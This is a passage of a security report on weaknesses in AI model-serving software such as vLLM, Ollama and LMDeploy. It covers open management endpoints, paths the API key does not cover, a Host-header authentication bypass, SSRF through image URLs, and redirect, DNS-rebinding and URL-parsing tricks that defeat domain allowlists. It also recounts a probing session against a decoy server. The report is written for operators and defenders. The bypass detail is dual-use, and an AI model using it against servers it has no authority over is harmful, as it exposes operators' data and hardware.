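# Unauthenticated model-serving endpoints: request forgery, remote model loading and exposed internal ports in AI inference servers

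## How model servers work and what they expose to the network

A model server, or inference server, is a program that loads a trained AI model and answers requests to run it. vLLM, Ollama, SGLang and LMDeploy are open-source examples. Companies and hobbyists install these programs on their own hardware so that other software can send questions to a model over a network. Security researchers keep finding the same few weaknesses: many of these servers answer anyone who can connect, fetch web addresses that callers supply, load models and files from untrusted sources, and open internal ports that accept every message. The damage an attacker can do depends largely on which parts of the server they can reach.

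### The path of one request

When someone types a question into a chat application that runs on vLLM, the application puts the question into an HTTP request, the same kind of message a web browser sends. It sends the request to the path /v1/chat/completions on the model server. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the several processes that then share the work of handling the request.

An API server process receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on. If the request includes an image or a recording, the API server loads that too, which can mean fetching it from a URL supplied by the caller. It then sends the prepared input to an engine core process over ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The engine core decides which waiting requests run at each step. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model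 has already processed so that the GPU doesn't have to compute them again. Worker processes, one per GPU, hold the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and do the computation. Each pass through the model normally produces one more token, so the engine core and workers repeat the step many times while the API server streams the answer back to the application.

On one machine with four GPUs this makes six processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. An eight-GPU machine that runs four copies of a model, each spread over two GPUs, has seventeen, because every copy gets its own engine core and API server, and a coordinator balances the load among them. Each of the four API servers connects to each of the four engine cores, which makes sixteen connections, not counting the workers' connections. Other engines similarly divide what users see as a single service into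 several connected processes. AMD's *ATOM architecture guide* describes separate engine processes that ZeroMQ links to the user-facing API, and mstar's *Architecture* describes a system from Stanford with an API server, a central coordinator and one worker per GPU.

### Inference, management and internal traffic

The inference interface runs the model on a caller's input. Most servers also have a management interface, which loads, copies, deletes or configures models. For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 158 API endpoints (individual functions that a program offers over the network) from the documentation of 15 deployment tools. Of these, 64 run models on text, images or audio, or produce embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Another 28 load, list, delete or inspect models, 19 handle files, and the rest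 do things like starting training jobs or managing notebook sessions. About 60% of the endpoints therefore do something other than run a model, but the 15 tools include chat front ends and programming notebooks, so these figures don't describe any single model server.

Inference and management can share one port. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, the HTTP server that answers chat requests also has paths for pausing generation, aborting requests in progress and updating the model's weights. The operator can set an API key, a secret string that callers must send, but vLLM checks it only on paths that begin with certain prefixes, such as /v1, and those three paths do not. An operator who sets a key may therefore protect the chat function but still let callers without the key change the model.

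Internal channels carry traffic between a model server's processes, and more of them are needed when a model is too big for one GPU. In vLLM's example, a model with 405 billion parameters has weights that take up about 810 gigabytes, while each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Splitting the weights over sixteen GPUs puts roughly 50 gigabytes on each, and the GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Much of this traffic runs through the distributed features of PyTorch, the Python library underneath many model servers. According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md*, these features have no authorization or encryption, for the sake of speed, and accept connections from anywhere, so anybody with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. The developers meant these channels for closed networks and left operators responsible for restricting access.

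Whether a port is considered public or internal depends more on who is meant to use it than on what it does. vLLM has an optional second port for gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. This port runs the model on a caller's input, just as the HTTP interface does, but vLLM's developers tell operators to treat it as private because it has neither authentication nor encryption.

### Ports, binding addresses and who can connect

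A network address identifies a machine, and a port number identifies a program on it. A program that listens on a port also binds to an address, which determines the network interfaces it accepts connections on. If it binds to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it binds to a private address such as 10.0.0.5, other machines on that internal network can connect too. The wildcard address 0.0.0.0 covers every interface on the machine, including a public one if there is one. A home router or a cloud provider's firewall may still block connections from the internet to a server bound to 0.0.0.0, but the server then depends on that barrier to stay unreachable from outside.

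Many operators run server software in sealed packages called containers, which add a second setting, port mapping. A program inside a container can bind to all of the container's interfaces and still be unreachable from outside until the operator maps its ports to the host machine. In its *Security Policy* for TorchServe, a model server it no longer maintains, PyTorch therefore asks operators to map the container's ports to loopback or to one specific address.

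A hypothetical server has a chat API on port 8000, management functions on port 9000 and an internal port, 5600, for its workers. The machine has a private address on an office network and a public internet address, with no firewall in front. The management and internal ports require no authentication.

| | Loopback (127.0.0.1) | Private address | All interfaces (0.0.0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat API, port 8000 | Only programs on the machine can use it | Staff can use it, outside customers cannot | Anyone can connect, which is fine if the API checks keys |
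| Management, port 9000 | Someone logged in to the machine can load or delete models | Any device in the office can | Anyone on the internet can |
| Internal, port 5600 | Local workers can connect, workers on a second machine cannot | Workers on both machines can connect, and so can every other device in the office | Anyone on the internet can send messages to the workers |

A careful operator would choose a column for each row separately. The chat API would listen on all interfaces and require a key, while management would stay on loopback. The internal port would also use loopback if one machine is enough, or a private address if the model spans two. The risk in the middle column is easy to underrate because "the office network" includes forgotten test servers, visitors' laptops and any machine an attacker has taken over through phishing. Loopback can still be reached through server-side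 request forgery, in which a stranger makes the server itself send a request from inside the machine.

Binding determines who can connect to a port, while authentication checks who is making a request and determines whether they get an answer. A port can have either protection without the other.

### Deserialization and pickle

Processes exchange bytes, but the programs running in them work with objects, such as a request with its text, settings and an attached picture. Serialization turns an object into bytes for sending or storing, and deserialization turns the bytes back into an object. Much of this software is written in Python, which includes a serialization format called pickle. Pickle handles a very wide range of Python objects, many of them automatically, so it is the easy choice for a programmer who just wants to pass data between two processes.

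According to Python's *pickle* documentation, pickle stores a function or class as its name and the name of its module, without the code. The program reading the pickle imports the module and looks up the name. Rebuilding an object can also involve calling what the program finds, so a malicious pickle can run code of its author's choosing while it is being read, before the receiving program can inspect the result. The documentation advises, "Only unpickle data you trust." JSON, a plain-text format, by default carries only some basic types, such as numbers, text and lists, and reading untrusted JSON does not in itself let the sender run code.

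Python's maintainers suggest cryptographically signing pickle data that someone might alter in transit. A signature limits who can have written the data, but loading it can still execute code. Pickle is therefore tolerable on an internal channel only as long as strangers can't write to that channel, and the address the channel is bound to may be all that keeps them out. vLLM also loads the contents of its cache directories without checking their integrity, and some of the file formats there can execute code, so anyone who can write to those directories may be able to run commands with the server's privileges.

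### What an intruder can gain

Most obviously, a stranger who can use the inference interface gets free computing time on expensive GPUs, leaving less for the server's intended users. A single request can use a lot of that time. By default, vLLM lets a caller ask for up to 16,384 alternative answers at once, though the project recommends a limit of around 64 or 128 on public servers.

Other users' prompts are a second target, and they may contain anything from source code to medical questions. An intruder who runs code in the API server can read them as they arrive. Hou and colleagues also cite an attack named PROMPTPEEK, which needs no break-in and reconstructs other users' prompts from access patterns in a shared KV cache.

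The weights matter most to an organisation that has trained or adapted its own model, because anyone who copies the files gets the product of that investment. An intruder with access to the management interface might also change the weights and leave the service running, and users would have a hard time noticing the change.

Stored credentials can extend the damage beyond the model, because servers commonly hold passwords or access tokens for model repositories, databases and storage. A cloud machine can also get its own credentials from a metadata service, at an address that only that machine can reach. An attacker who can run commands on the server has a foothold in the private network and can use it to try other machines, including through internal ports that outsiders could not reach. The extent of the damage depends partly on the account that runs the server, because the attacker inherits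 its privileges.

### A missing check, a reachable service and a coding flaw

News reports about "vulnerable AI servers" tend not to distinguish between three conditions. The software may not check who is sending a request, often because its developers decided it did not need to. The network may expose the service to people the operator never meant to serve. Or the code may contain a bug that makes it do something its developers did not intend.

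Missing authentication, network exposure and software bugs each usually do little harm on their own. A management port without authentication serves the local user when it is bound to loopback on a single-user machine. A port open to the whole internet rejects unauthorized requests if its key check works. An attacker can't exploit a bug in a program they can't send anything to.

Two of these conditions together can give an attacker access. If strangers can reach a port that has no authentication check, they can use the GPUs, even though all the code works as designed. If that port is one of PyTorch's internal channels, they can run commands, again without any coding flaw. When a port is reachable and its code has a flaw, an attacker can get past a check that does exist, as OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) records for vLLM's API key. If a port has a missing check and a flaw but only the office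 network can reach it, an intruder already in that network can use it to get onto the server.

The rule has exceptions, such as a malicious model file, which needs no open port because the victim downloads it into the network. But the distinction still determines who has to act. Developers have to patch a coding flaw, but installing that patch doesn't protect a server that was working as designed on the wrong network. Operators have to fix the server's reachability. Responsibility for the missing authentication check is disputed, because developers could add one to the server and operators could put a gateway that has one in front of it.

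### Reading a CVE record and a CVSS score

CVE records, the public record of software vulnerabilities, cover these conditions unevenly. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program publish the records and give each one an identifier, such as CVE-2026-48746. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations should count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but may leave out defaults that are well documented and widely known. They should not count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the settings. An operator who opens a management port to the internet by hand can therefore have a serious problem that no CVE describes, and a search of the CVE list will tend to undercount such problems.

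The year in a CVE identifier is the year of disclosure, publication or reservation, so it is a poor guide to the age of the faulty code. A record must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the vulnerability, and it should list the fixed versions. A contested record may be tagged "disputed", with an explanation. The vLLM vulnerability affects versions from 0.3.0 up to, but not including, 0.22.0, which contains the fix. It lets a caller use the API without the key the operator configured. Its cause is classified as CWE-444, the code in a standard catalogue of weakness types for two programs interpreting the same HTTP request differently. An operator mainly needs to know whether the installed version is older than 0.22.0 and whether anything besides that key keeps strangers out.

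Many records also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current versions, scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical. Two metrics matter a great deal for model servers: "attack vector", which is "network" if the flaw can be exploited remotely, and "privileges required", which is "none" if the attacker needs no account. Both values raise the score, so a flaw in an interface without authentication tends to score high.

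The CVSS base score, the number people usually quote, doesn't account for how a particular installation is set up. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, specifies in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) that if an attack requires a certain configuration, analysts must assume the software is configured that way. They therefore score a flaw in an optional feature as if the feature were switched on. Protections such as firewalls are covered by separate environmental metrics, which only the operator can fill in. The US National Vulnerability Database states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." When a vendor withholds details of a vulnerability, the database's analysts assume the worst, and they give a record with no details at all a score of 10.0.

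Until April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, added its own score to every record. After CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer routinely score records that the submitting organisation had already scored. The only score on a recent CVE may therefore come from the project whose code was at fault, or from the organisation that reported it.

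## Interfaces that answer without checking who is asking

Missing authentication is a weakness only when the requested function needs it. Most public websites, for example, can rightly serve pages to anyone. MITRE's *CWE-306*, the entry for this flaw in the standard catalogue of weakness types, covers functions that require "a provable user identity" and functions that use a lot of resources. The resource condition matters for model servers because even a harmless question to a large model occupies expensive GPUs.

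The definition applies to individual functions, so a server can authenticate callers to its chat function and still have the weakness if it doesn't authenticate callers to the function that deletes models. The harm depends on the function, because an unauthenticated caller effectively gets that function's privileges.

Authentication on a model server can be absent, partial or bypassable. It is absent if the server never checks credentials, and partial if the server checks them on some paths but not on others that expose equally sensitive functions. The partial case fits a narrower MITRE entry, CWE-288, which covers bypasses through "an alternate path or channel". Authentication is bypassable if a check covers the function but a coding flaw lets callers get past it.

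Documentation usually makes it clear when a server has no authentication at all. A quick test can miss partial authentication, because the operator may happen to try a path that requires it. An operator may not learn of an authentication bypass until a researcher reports it.

### Ollama: no check at all

Many people use Ollama to run models on their own computers. According to its documentation, the local API needs no authentication. By default, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, so only software on the same machine can connect. An operator can change the binding address with the OLLAMA_HOST setting to let other machines connect, and they can then use the same API without authentication.

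Ollama imitates parts of the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs so that existing applications can connect to it. Those applications tend to require an API key, and Ollama's example code supplies a dummy key with the comment "required but ignored". Someone who enters a long random key in a chat application may therefore think they have secured the server, even though it would accept any other string.

The API puts inference and management side by side. The table sorts its main functions by what a stranger could do with them.

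| Function | What a stranger could do |
|---|---|
| List, show | See which models are installed and how the owner has configured them |
| Generate, chat, embed | Run any installed model on the owner's hardware |
| Pull | Make the server download models, using up bandwidth and disk space |
| Push | Publish a model from the server, if the owner has set up an Ollama account |
| Create, copy | Add models, including variants of an existing model with new instructions |
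| Delete | Remove a model and its data |

An operator who opens the port so that colleagues can chat with a model also lets them delete it. Even the inference functions give callers a little control over the server. According to Ollama's API specification, a caller can tell the server to unload a model from memory immediately, and the next user then has to wait for it to reload.

Deletion is the most obvious harm, but the owner will probably notice it, whereas a replaced model is harder to spot. Applications request a model from Ollama by name, and a name can point to any model. Ollama's documentation suggests copying a local model to a name such as claude-3-5-sonnet for tools that rely on such names. The create function can build a new model from an existing one and embed a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. A stranger with access to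 both delete and create could therefore put an altered model under a familiar name, and the applications that use that name would keep running as before.

Push is the only function in the table that depends on credentials. Uploading to Ollama's model library requires an account and a registered public key. Ollama also requires authentication to download private models and to run models on its cloud servers. But once the owner has signed in, the local server automatically authenticates requests that need the cloud, including those that arrive through the local API, without checking who sent them. A stranger who can reach the server can then use cloud models in the owner's name, which makes the exposed server more valuable to an intruder. Owners who don't need the cloud features can turn them off.

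### vLLM: a key that covers some paths

vLLM does have a check, the optional API key (set with --api-key), but it covers only some paths. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, traced how this works in the source code of version 0.33.0. The check looks at the beginning of the requested path. If the path starts with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere, the caller needs the key. Every other path goes through.

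According to an earlier edition of vLLM's security guide, the key protected only /v1, which left a text-generation function under /inference open. A later edition added /v2 and /inference to the protected prefixes, and the newest adds /cohere. Meanwhile, the list of control functions that the key doesn't protect has grown from three to nine, though some of the nine only report the server's status. A new function is still open unless its developer puts it under a protected prefix. Requiring the key for everything except a short list of exceptions would be safer, because a new function would be protected even if its developer forgot to protect it.

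In its newest guide, vLLM lists these among the functions that answer without the key:

| Purpose | Open paths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | /invocations, /generative_scoring, /pooling, /classify, /score, /rerank | Run the model on the caller's input |
| Control | /pause, /resume, /abort_requests, /scale_elastic_ep, /update_weights | Stop or restart generation, discard requests in progress, trigger scaling, change the weights |
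| Information | /version, /load, /health, /ping | Report the software version, the current load and whether the server is running |

Whether a request needs the key depends on its path, which produces some odd results. The scoring function needs a key at /v1/score but not at /score. Where an operator has enabled it, loading a LoRA adapter (a small add-on that changes how a model behaves) needs the key because its path begins with /v1, but updating the model's weights does not. These differences are hard to read as judgements about risk.

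The most important open path is /invocations. vLLM provides it for compatibility with SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models, and it leads to the same inference functions as the paths under /v1. A stranger can therefore use it to run the inference that the operator meant to protect with a key. Users would soon complain if somebody called /pause, but extra inference may look like ordinary traffic. The operator may also have tested the usual chat path, seen the server refuse a request without a key, and concluded that inference was protected.

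On 9 November 2026 Chaudary showed the difference in a small experiment. A request without a key to /v1/chat/completions got status 401 (unauthorized), while the same request to /invocations got 200 (success). Chaudary had no GPU on the test machine and did not run a full vLLM server. The test put vLLM's unmodified authentication code in front of two stand-in paths that shared one function, which returned a fixed sentence. The 200 response shows that the check lets the request through, but not that a model answered it. For that, Chaudary relied on the source code of the same version, in which /invocations passes a valid request to the matching inference function. vLLM's guide describes the same behaviour, so there is little reason to doubt the result on a real server. Chaudary did not report it as a bug because it is documented.

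Setting VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE to 1 turns on development mode, which adds debugging endpoints that the API key does not protect. One reveals the detailed server configuration. Others clear the caches or stop the service by putting the engine to sleep. The most dangerous, /collective_rpc, lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine. The vLLM project calls it "extremely dangerous" and tells operators never to enable development mode in production. The mode is off by default, so the likely victim is an operator who turned it on to investigate a problem and forgot to turn it off.

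Other optional features can also expose endpoints without authentication. Plugins can add paths to the server, and unless those paths start with a covered prefix, the plugin's author has to write the authentication check. The separate gRPC port doesn't require a key, and it listens on the same address as the HTTP server. If an operator makes the HTTP server public and then enables gRPC for internal use, the gRPC port is public too unless a firewall blocks it. Strangers could then run the model, pause generation or, in some setups, shut the engine down. MITRE describes the general mistake, in which developers authenticate callers on the main channel and then open a second one that they assume is private.

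Even on the covered paths, the server checks only that the caller has a valid key, not who the caller is. A customer who is allowed to chat with the model therefore holds the same credential that protects adapter loading. For this reason, the vLLM project advises operators who enable adapter loading to restrict it to trusted administrators by other means, such as a reverse proxy that forwards only approved requests.

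### A check that callers could get past

Until version 0.22.0, the key did not reliably protect the paths under /v1 either. The flaw, CVE-2026-48746, arose because two parts of the software could derive different paths from the same request.

vLLM uses Starlette, a Python library that receives web requests and directs each one to the right function. A web request contains a path and, separately, a Host header, which names the site the caller wants. Starlette combined the two to rebuild the full web address, and it did not check that the header was well formed. As GitHub's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) explains, vLLM's key check took the path from this rebuilt address, while the routing code used the path in the original request. A caller who tampered with the header could make the check see a path that needed no key, and the routing code would still run the protected function.

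The security firm X41 D-Sec found the problem during an audit of vLLM's source code. OSTIF, a non-profit that organises security audits of open-source software, managed the audit. According to GitHub, vLLM servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx were not affected.

Because the cause lay in Starlette, other programs built on it were also affected. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026) names LiteLLM, a gateway that applications use to reach many models, and warns that attackers might gain access to its administration and key-management functions. Any program built on Starlette is at risk if it bases a security decision on the rebuilt path and strangers can reach the program directly.

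Starlette's flaw received a severity score of 6.5 (moderate), while vLLM's received 9.1 (critical). OSTIF objects that the lower score badly understates the harm to programs that use the library. The complaint seems fair from an operator's point of view, but it's hard to see how any single score could have been right. Starlette doesn't hold any models or keys itself, so the damage depends on what other developers built on top of it, which a person scoring the library can't know. Someone who sees a moderate flaw in a list of dependencies needs to find out which of their own programs rely on the faulty part.

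For vLLM, the 9.1 score may overstate what the bypass added. An attacker who could reach the server directly could already run the model through /invocations without a key, at least in versions that had that endpoint. The bypass mattered more for functions that exist only on protected paths, such as retrieving an earlier response by its identifier. It also exposed adapter loading on servers where the operator had enabled it.

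Version 0.22.0 fixed the authentication check but did not extend it to every path. Chaudary's request to /invocations got past the authentication code in version 0.33.0, which already included the fix. An operator who updates because of the critical CVE may therefore trust the key too much.

### Functions that are meant to be open

Some functions should be open to anyone, so an unauthenticated path is not necessarily a flaw. MITRE warns that automated tools that look for missing authentication may wrongly flag functions designed for public use. It advises dividing software into areas, from anonymous to administrative, and deciding which of them require a proven identity.

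If a university puts a chatbot online for the public to try without logging in, it seems too strict to call this a weakness, even though a literal reading of CWE-306 would do so because each answer consumes a lot of computing power. The university has chosen to spend that computing power on strangers, and it can limit how much each visitor uses. But its decision covers only the chat function. If the chatbot runs on vLLM and visitors can reach the whole HTTP port, they can also call /pause and /update_weights, which the university surely didn't intend. If it runs on an exposed Ollama server, any visitor can delete the model.

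Leaving health checks open is easier to justify. A load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, regularly asks each one whether it is still working. Giving it a key would be a nuisance, and the reply takes almost no work to produce. In Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, the table for the company's own vLLM-based server marks /health and /ping as open, which is reasonable, and three functions under /v1 as protected. But the table has only these five rows and does not mention /invocations, so a reader could conclude that a stranger can reach only the health checks. The /version function is riskier than it looks, because an attacker who sees a number below 0.22.0 can infer that the key check may have the Host header flaw.

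A metrics page is harder to classify. vLLM's /metrics path supplies figures to Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, and Chaudary found that it, too, answered without a key. The figures cover the model in use, tokens processed, queue length and the state of the KV cache. A visitor can't change anything there, and producing the page takes few resources, so the resource part of the definition doesn't apply. Whether the function needs a proven identity depends on what the figures reveal. For a hobbyist they are probably harmless. But if a company sells access to a model, a competitor who checked the page every hour could estimate how much business it does and when its customers are active, so the company should treat the missing check as a weakness.

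## Server-side request forgery through image and other URLs

A caller with a valid key can still misuse a server that fetches URLs on request. In server-side request forgery (SSRF, MITRE's CWE-918), an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination the attacker picks. The attacker can then reach whatever the server can reach, such as a database on a private address or an admin page bound to loopback.

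Callers have little opportunity to make a server send requests through text-only chat. They have much more when a model accepts images, audio or video, because the widely copied OpenAI request format lets them supply a link for the server to fetch in place of an image. Callers can also include the file in the request as encoded text, but encoding makes it about a third larger, and a link is simpler if the image is already online.

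Fetching a URL supplied by an unknown caller is therefore an intended feature, but the same code will fetch either a photo or an internal admin page. Developers who offer this feature have to decide which destinations to allow. LMDeploy's developers at first set no limits, while vLLM's developers left the decision to operators. The risk is even greater when a caller can choose the URL from which the server loads an entire model.

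### What a caller learns from a fetch

In the simplest case, called full-response SSRF, the server returns whatever it downloaded, so the caller can read an internal page from outside. In blind SSRF, the caller never sees the content and has to work out what happened from errors, delays or other side effects.

Request forgery through image loaders is usually blind, because most internal services return text, which does not decode as an image. In vLLM's source code, a download that isn't a recognisable image produces an error, but the caller can still infer from that error that something answered at the address. A closed port usually refuses the connection at once, whereas if a firewall silently drops the traffic, the server waits until the request times out. According to vLLM's *Environment Variables*, the default timeout is five seconds for an image, ten for audio and thirty for video. A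 caller can use such differences to map the internal network, as OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025), an advisory about vLLM, points out.

If the internal address holds an image, such as a scanned contract or a chart on a monitoring page, the loader will decode it. The caller can then ask the model to describe the image, which reveals nearly as much as seeing the full response.

Callers can also supply the address of a server they control and watch for a request. If one arrives, it confirms that the model server fetches links and can reach the open internet.

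Blind forgery can also do damage, because some internal services act on a simple request. OSV's example is llm-d, a system that coordinates vLLM servers in a cluster. A forged request to one of its internal management functions could misreport how full the KV cache is, and llm-d might then add or remove capacity unnecessarily, or shut down. But an image loader sends only plain GET requests with no message body, so it can't trigger internal functions that need anything more.

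### The LMDeploy case

LMDeploy, a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, serves text models and models that accept images. In February 2026 Igor Stepansky of the security company Orca tested its image loader. GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026) explains that the loader checked only that a link began with "http" before fetching it. It also lists among the root causes that the server, by default, listened on all interfaces and required no API key. On a machine with a public address and no firewall, anyone could therefore exploit the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 (high) and names 0.12.3 as the first fixed version.

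The advisory describes an attacker who receives cloud credentials, but Stepansky's proof shows only that the loader would fetch an internal address, which is the flaw. Stepansky called the loading function directly, and a listener on the same machine received the request. The test does not show whether the caller would receive text through software that expects an image.

LMDeploy published the advisory in its own GitHub repository on 18 April 2026, and GitHub added it to its main advisory database at 15:04 UTC on 21 April. At 03:35 the next morning, someone tried the flaw on a decoy server run by the cloud security company Sysdig. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) puts the delay at 12 hours and 31 minutes, counted from the listing in the main database because advisories in single repositories are hard to search for. Counted from the first publication, the delay was about three and a half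 days, which is still much shorter than a monthly update cycle. Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the advisory went live, so it may have missed earlier attempts.

The session lasted about eight and a half minutes and consisted of ten requests, six through the image loader and four directly to LMDeploy's own API.

| Time (UTC) | Request | What the attacker could hope to learn |
|---|---|---|
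| 03:35:22 | Image link to the cloud metadata service | The machine's cloud credentials |
| 03:37:45 | Image link to loopback port 6379 | Whether Redis, a fast data store, runs there |
| 03:41:07 | Image link to a public callback service | Whether the server fetches links and can reach the internet |
| Up to 03:41:58 | Direct requests for the start page and the list of API functions, and a chat request without an image | Which other functions exist |
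| 03:42:35 | Direct request to a function that disconnects one engine from another | Whether it answers without authentication |
| 03:43:17 to 03:43:53 | Image links to loopback ports 8080, 3306 and 80 | Whether a second web service, a MySQL database or an ordinary web server runs there |

The request at 03:42:35 targeted LMDeploy's engine connections and was not SSRF. LMDeploy can divide its work between several engines, and in the affected versions the functions that manage their connections had no authentication by default. A caller who knew an engine's identifier could disconnect it. This attacker sent an empty message with no identifier, so the request was probably a test.

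Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concludes that the attacker built the exploit from the advisory's text. The advisory contains a complete sample request, and the attacker's first request used the same model name and metadata address. The attacker could have copied that sample without AI, though Sysdig may be right that language models generally speed up such attacks by turning detailed advisories into working exploits. The three probes in 36 seconds, which Sysdig attributes to a script, came 19 and 17 seconds apart, so a person could just as well have typed them.

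### What a decoy can show

The log is good evidence of intent, because someone who wanted a picture described would have no reason to request the metadata service and then a database port. It also shows that an attacker will target fairly obscure software. LMDeploy had 7,798 stars on GitHub, about a tenth as many as vLLM or Ollama by Sysdig's comparison.

The session can't show that anyone lost anything, because a decoy has no real credentials to steal. Sysdig reports what "would" have happened on a real server, such as the callback arriving. Estimating the number of victims would require knowing how many LMDeploy servers were online, how many served image models in a vulnerable version, and what they could reach. The session doesn't identify the attacker either, since all ten requests came from one address in Hong Kong, which Sysdig notes may have been a proxy or a rented machine. The log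 records one visitor trying the flaw on a decoy, which is narrower than the claim in Sysdig's headline that attackers exploited LMDeploy "in 12 hours".

In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran imitations of several AI services for eight weeks. They draw no conclusions about attackers in general because they used only one server. Their decoys never fetch a link that a visitor supplies. This keeps attackers from using them against third parties, but a visitor who tests for a callback will notice that none arrives.

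### vLLM's list of allowed domains

vLLM's image loader had the same flaw, CVE-2025-6242, which became public in October 2025. It affected versions from 0.5.0 up to, but not including, 0.11.0, and received a score of 7.1. OSV's record assumes that the attacker has some basic access, such as a customer's key, whereas the LMDeploy record assumes none.

The fix added a setting, --allowed-media-domains, where an operator lists the domains that vLLM may fetch media from. The loader rejects any link whose host name does not exactly match an entry on the list, so listing a domain does not allow its subdomains.

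If the list is empty, vLLM skips the check. A server upgraded to 0.11.0 with no other changes therefore still fetches any address, although a tool that compares version numbers will report the vulnerability as fixed. Miggo, a security company, recommended that an empty list block all outside media until an administrator named some sites. That would have broken every application that sends ordinary image links, a real drawback for a widely used program, but operators would have noticed the failure and could have fixed it with one setting. Nothing similar alerts them when a server fetches too much.

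A list of allowed sites works well for a company that keeps its customers' uploads on one storage domain, but it is impractical for a public chatbot whose users paste links from anywhere. The chatbot's developers could have the chat application download each picture and pass the file to vLLM, but then the application needs protection against SSRF.

OSV's advisory also recommends against leaving the problem to the system that manages the cluster. That system can detect that vLLM is opening a connection, but it can't easily distinguish vLLM's own requests from those a user provoked. Sysdig tells operators to allow outbound connections only to model storage and logging. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a network rule can block destinations that a model server never needs, but can't determine whether a particular request to a service the server does need is legitimate.

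The same setting reduces the risk of a simpler abuse, in which a caller links to a very large file to exhaust the server's memory or bandwidth. vLLM now also rejects any download over 256 megabytes by default.

### Why checking a URL is hard

Both projects made mistakes more than once when checking whether a link pointed to an allowed destination.

LMDeploy began checking links in version 0.12.3, and by version 0.14.0 it refused any address that was not publicly routable. But it checked only the first address and then automatically followed redirects, which are server responses that send the client to another address. OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* describes how an attacker could submit a link to their own public site, which passed the check, and have that site redirect LMDeploy to loopback or the metadata service. OX Security confirmed this on a local installation. The fix disables automatic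 redirect following and checks every address in the chain.

George Chen, who found the flaw, reported it privately on 12 June 2026 and published it on 18 July after receiving no reply. The developers merged a fix two days later. OX Security criticises the developers' silence and the publication of a working example. Still, the timing suggests that publication prompted the fix, although operators then had a publicly known flaw and no numbered release to install.

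The published scores for this flaw are hard to reconcile. MITRE's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* (2026) gives 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 because other systems may lose confidential data. OX Security quotes 9.2, based on a rating of no confidentiality loss and high integrity loss. That rating fits poorly with a flaw used mainly to read data.

vLLM followed redirects by default in version 0.13.0, and its current guide advises operators to set VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS to 0. Otherwise the list of allowed domains is only as strong as the weakest site on it, because any listed site that will redirect visitors to an arbitrary address lets an attacker out. Turning redirects off can break legitimate links. GitHub, which appears in the guide's own example list, redirects some file downloads to another domain.

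A link usually contains a domain name, and the server has to look up its numeric address. The domain's owner controls the answer and can change it between lookups. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the server looks up the name for its check and gets a harmless public address, then the HTTP library looks it up again for the fetch and gets a loopback address. The fix suggested in Stepansky's advisory is vulnerable to this attack because its code looks up the address, returns only "safe" or "not safe", and leaves the fetch to a second lookup. Checking every redirect doesn't help if each check is also followed by a second lookup. To prevent the attack, the server has to connect to the exact address it checked. A list of allowed domain names, like vLLM's, is safer here because an attacker would need to control the DNS records of a listed domain.

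Two pieces of software can also parse the same link differently, much as vLLM's key check and routing code derived different paths from one request. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026), vLLM used one Python library to find the host name for its check and another to make the request. The libraries follow different standards and handle backslashes differently, so a caller could write a link that passed the check as an allowed site but sent the request elsewhere. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) lists the flaw as disclosed in January 2026 and fixed in version 0.14.1.

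vLLM's developers switched the check to the library that made the requests. But vLLM has two functions for fetching media, and the asynchronous one, which lets the server do other work while it waits, makes its requests through a third library. That library read backslashes in yet another way, as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) explains, so the same kind of link worked again until version 0.17.0. This second bypass, CVE-2026-25960, scored 5.4 where the first had scored 7.1. Both let a caller get around the same list, and the gap comes mostly from analysts rating the possible loss of confidential data as low in one case and high in the other. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* labels the flaw critical right above its score of 5.4, which is only medium.

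A correct check doesn't protect code that never calls it. vLLM's batch runner, which processes a file of prepared requests, had its own download function for audio, which ignored the list of allowed domains, according to GCVE's copy of the advisory. OSV's *CVE-2026-34753* (2026) dates that flaw to April. OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), from August, covers the code for one model family, MiMo-V2-Omni. That code loaded images and audio itself, bypassing both the list and vLLM's restriction on local files, so a caller could make the server read any file that the vLLM process could open.

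| vLLM flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | No limit on which hosts the loader would contact | 0.11.0, if the operator sets a list |
| CVE-2026-24779 | The check and the request read a link differently | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-25960 | The same, in the asynchronous function | 0.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-34753 | The batch runner had its own download code with no check | 0.19.0 |
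| CVE-2026-73560 | One model's loader had its own download code with no check | 0.26.0 |

The two parsing flaws let a caller bypass the list of allowed domains. Patching them does not reduce the SSRF risk on a server that has no such list. The last flaw matters to everyone who runs the affected model, because it exposes local files.

### LiteLLM: a request that carries a key

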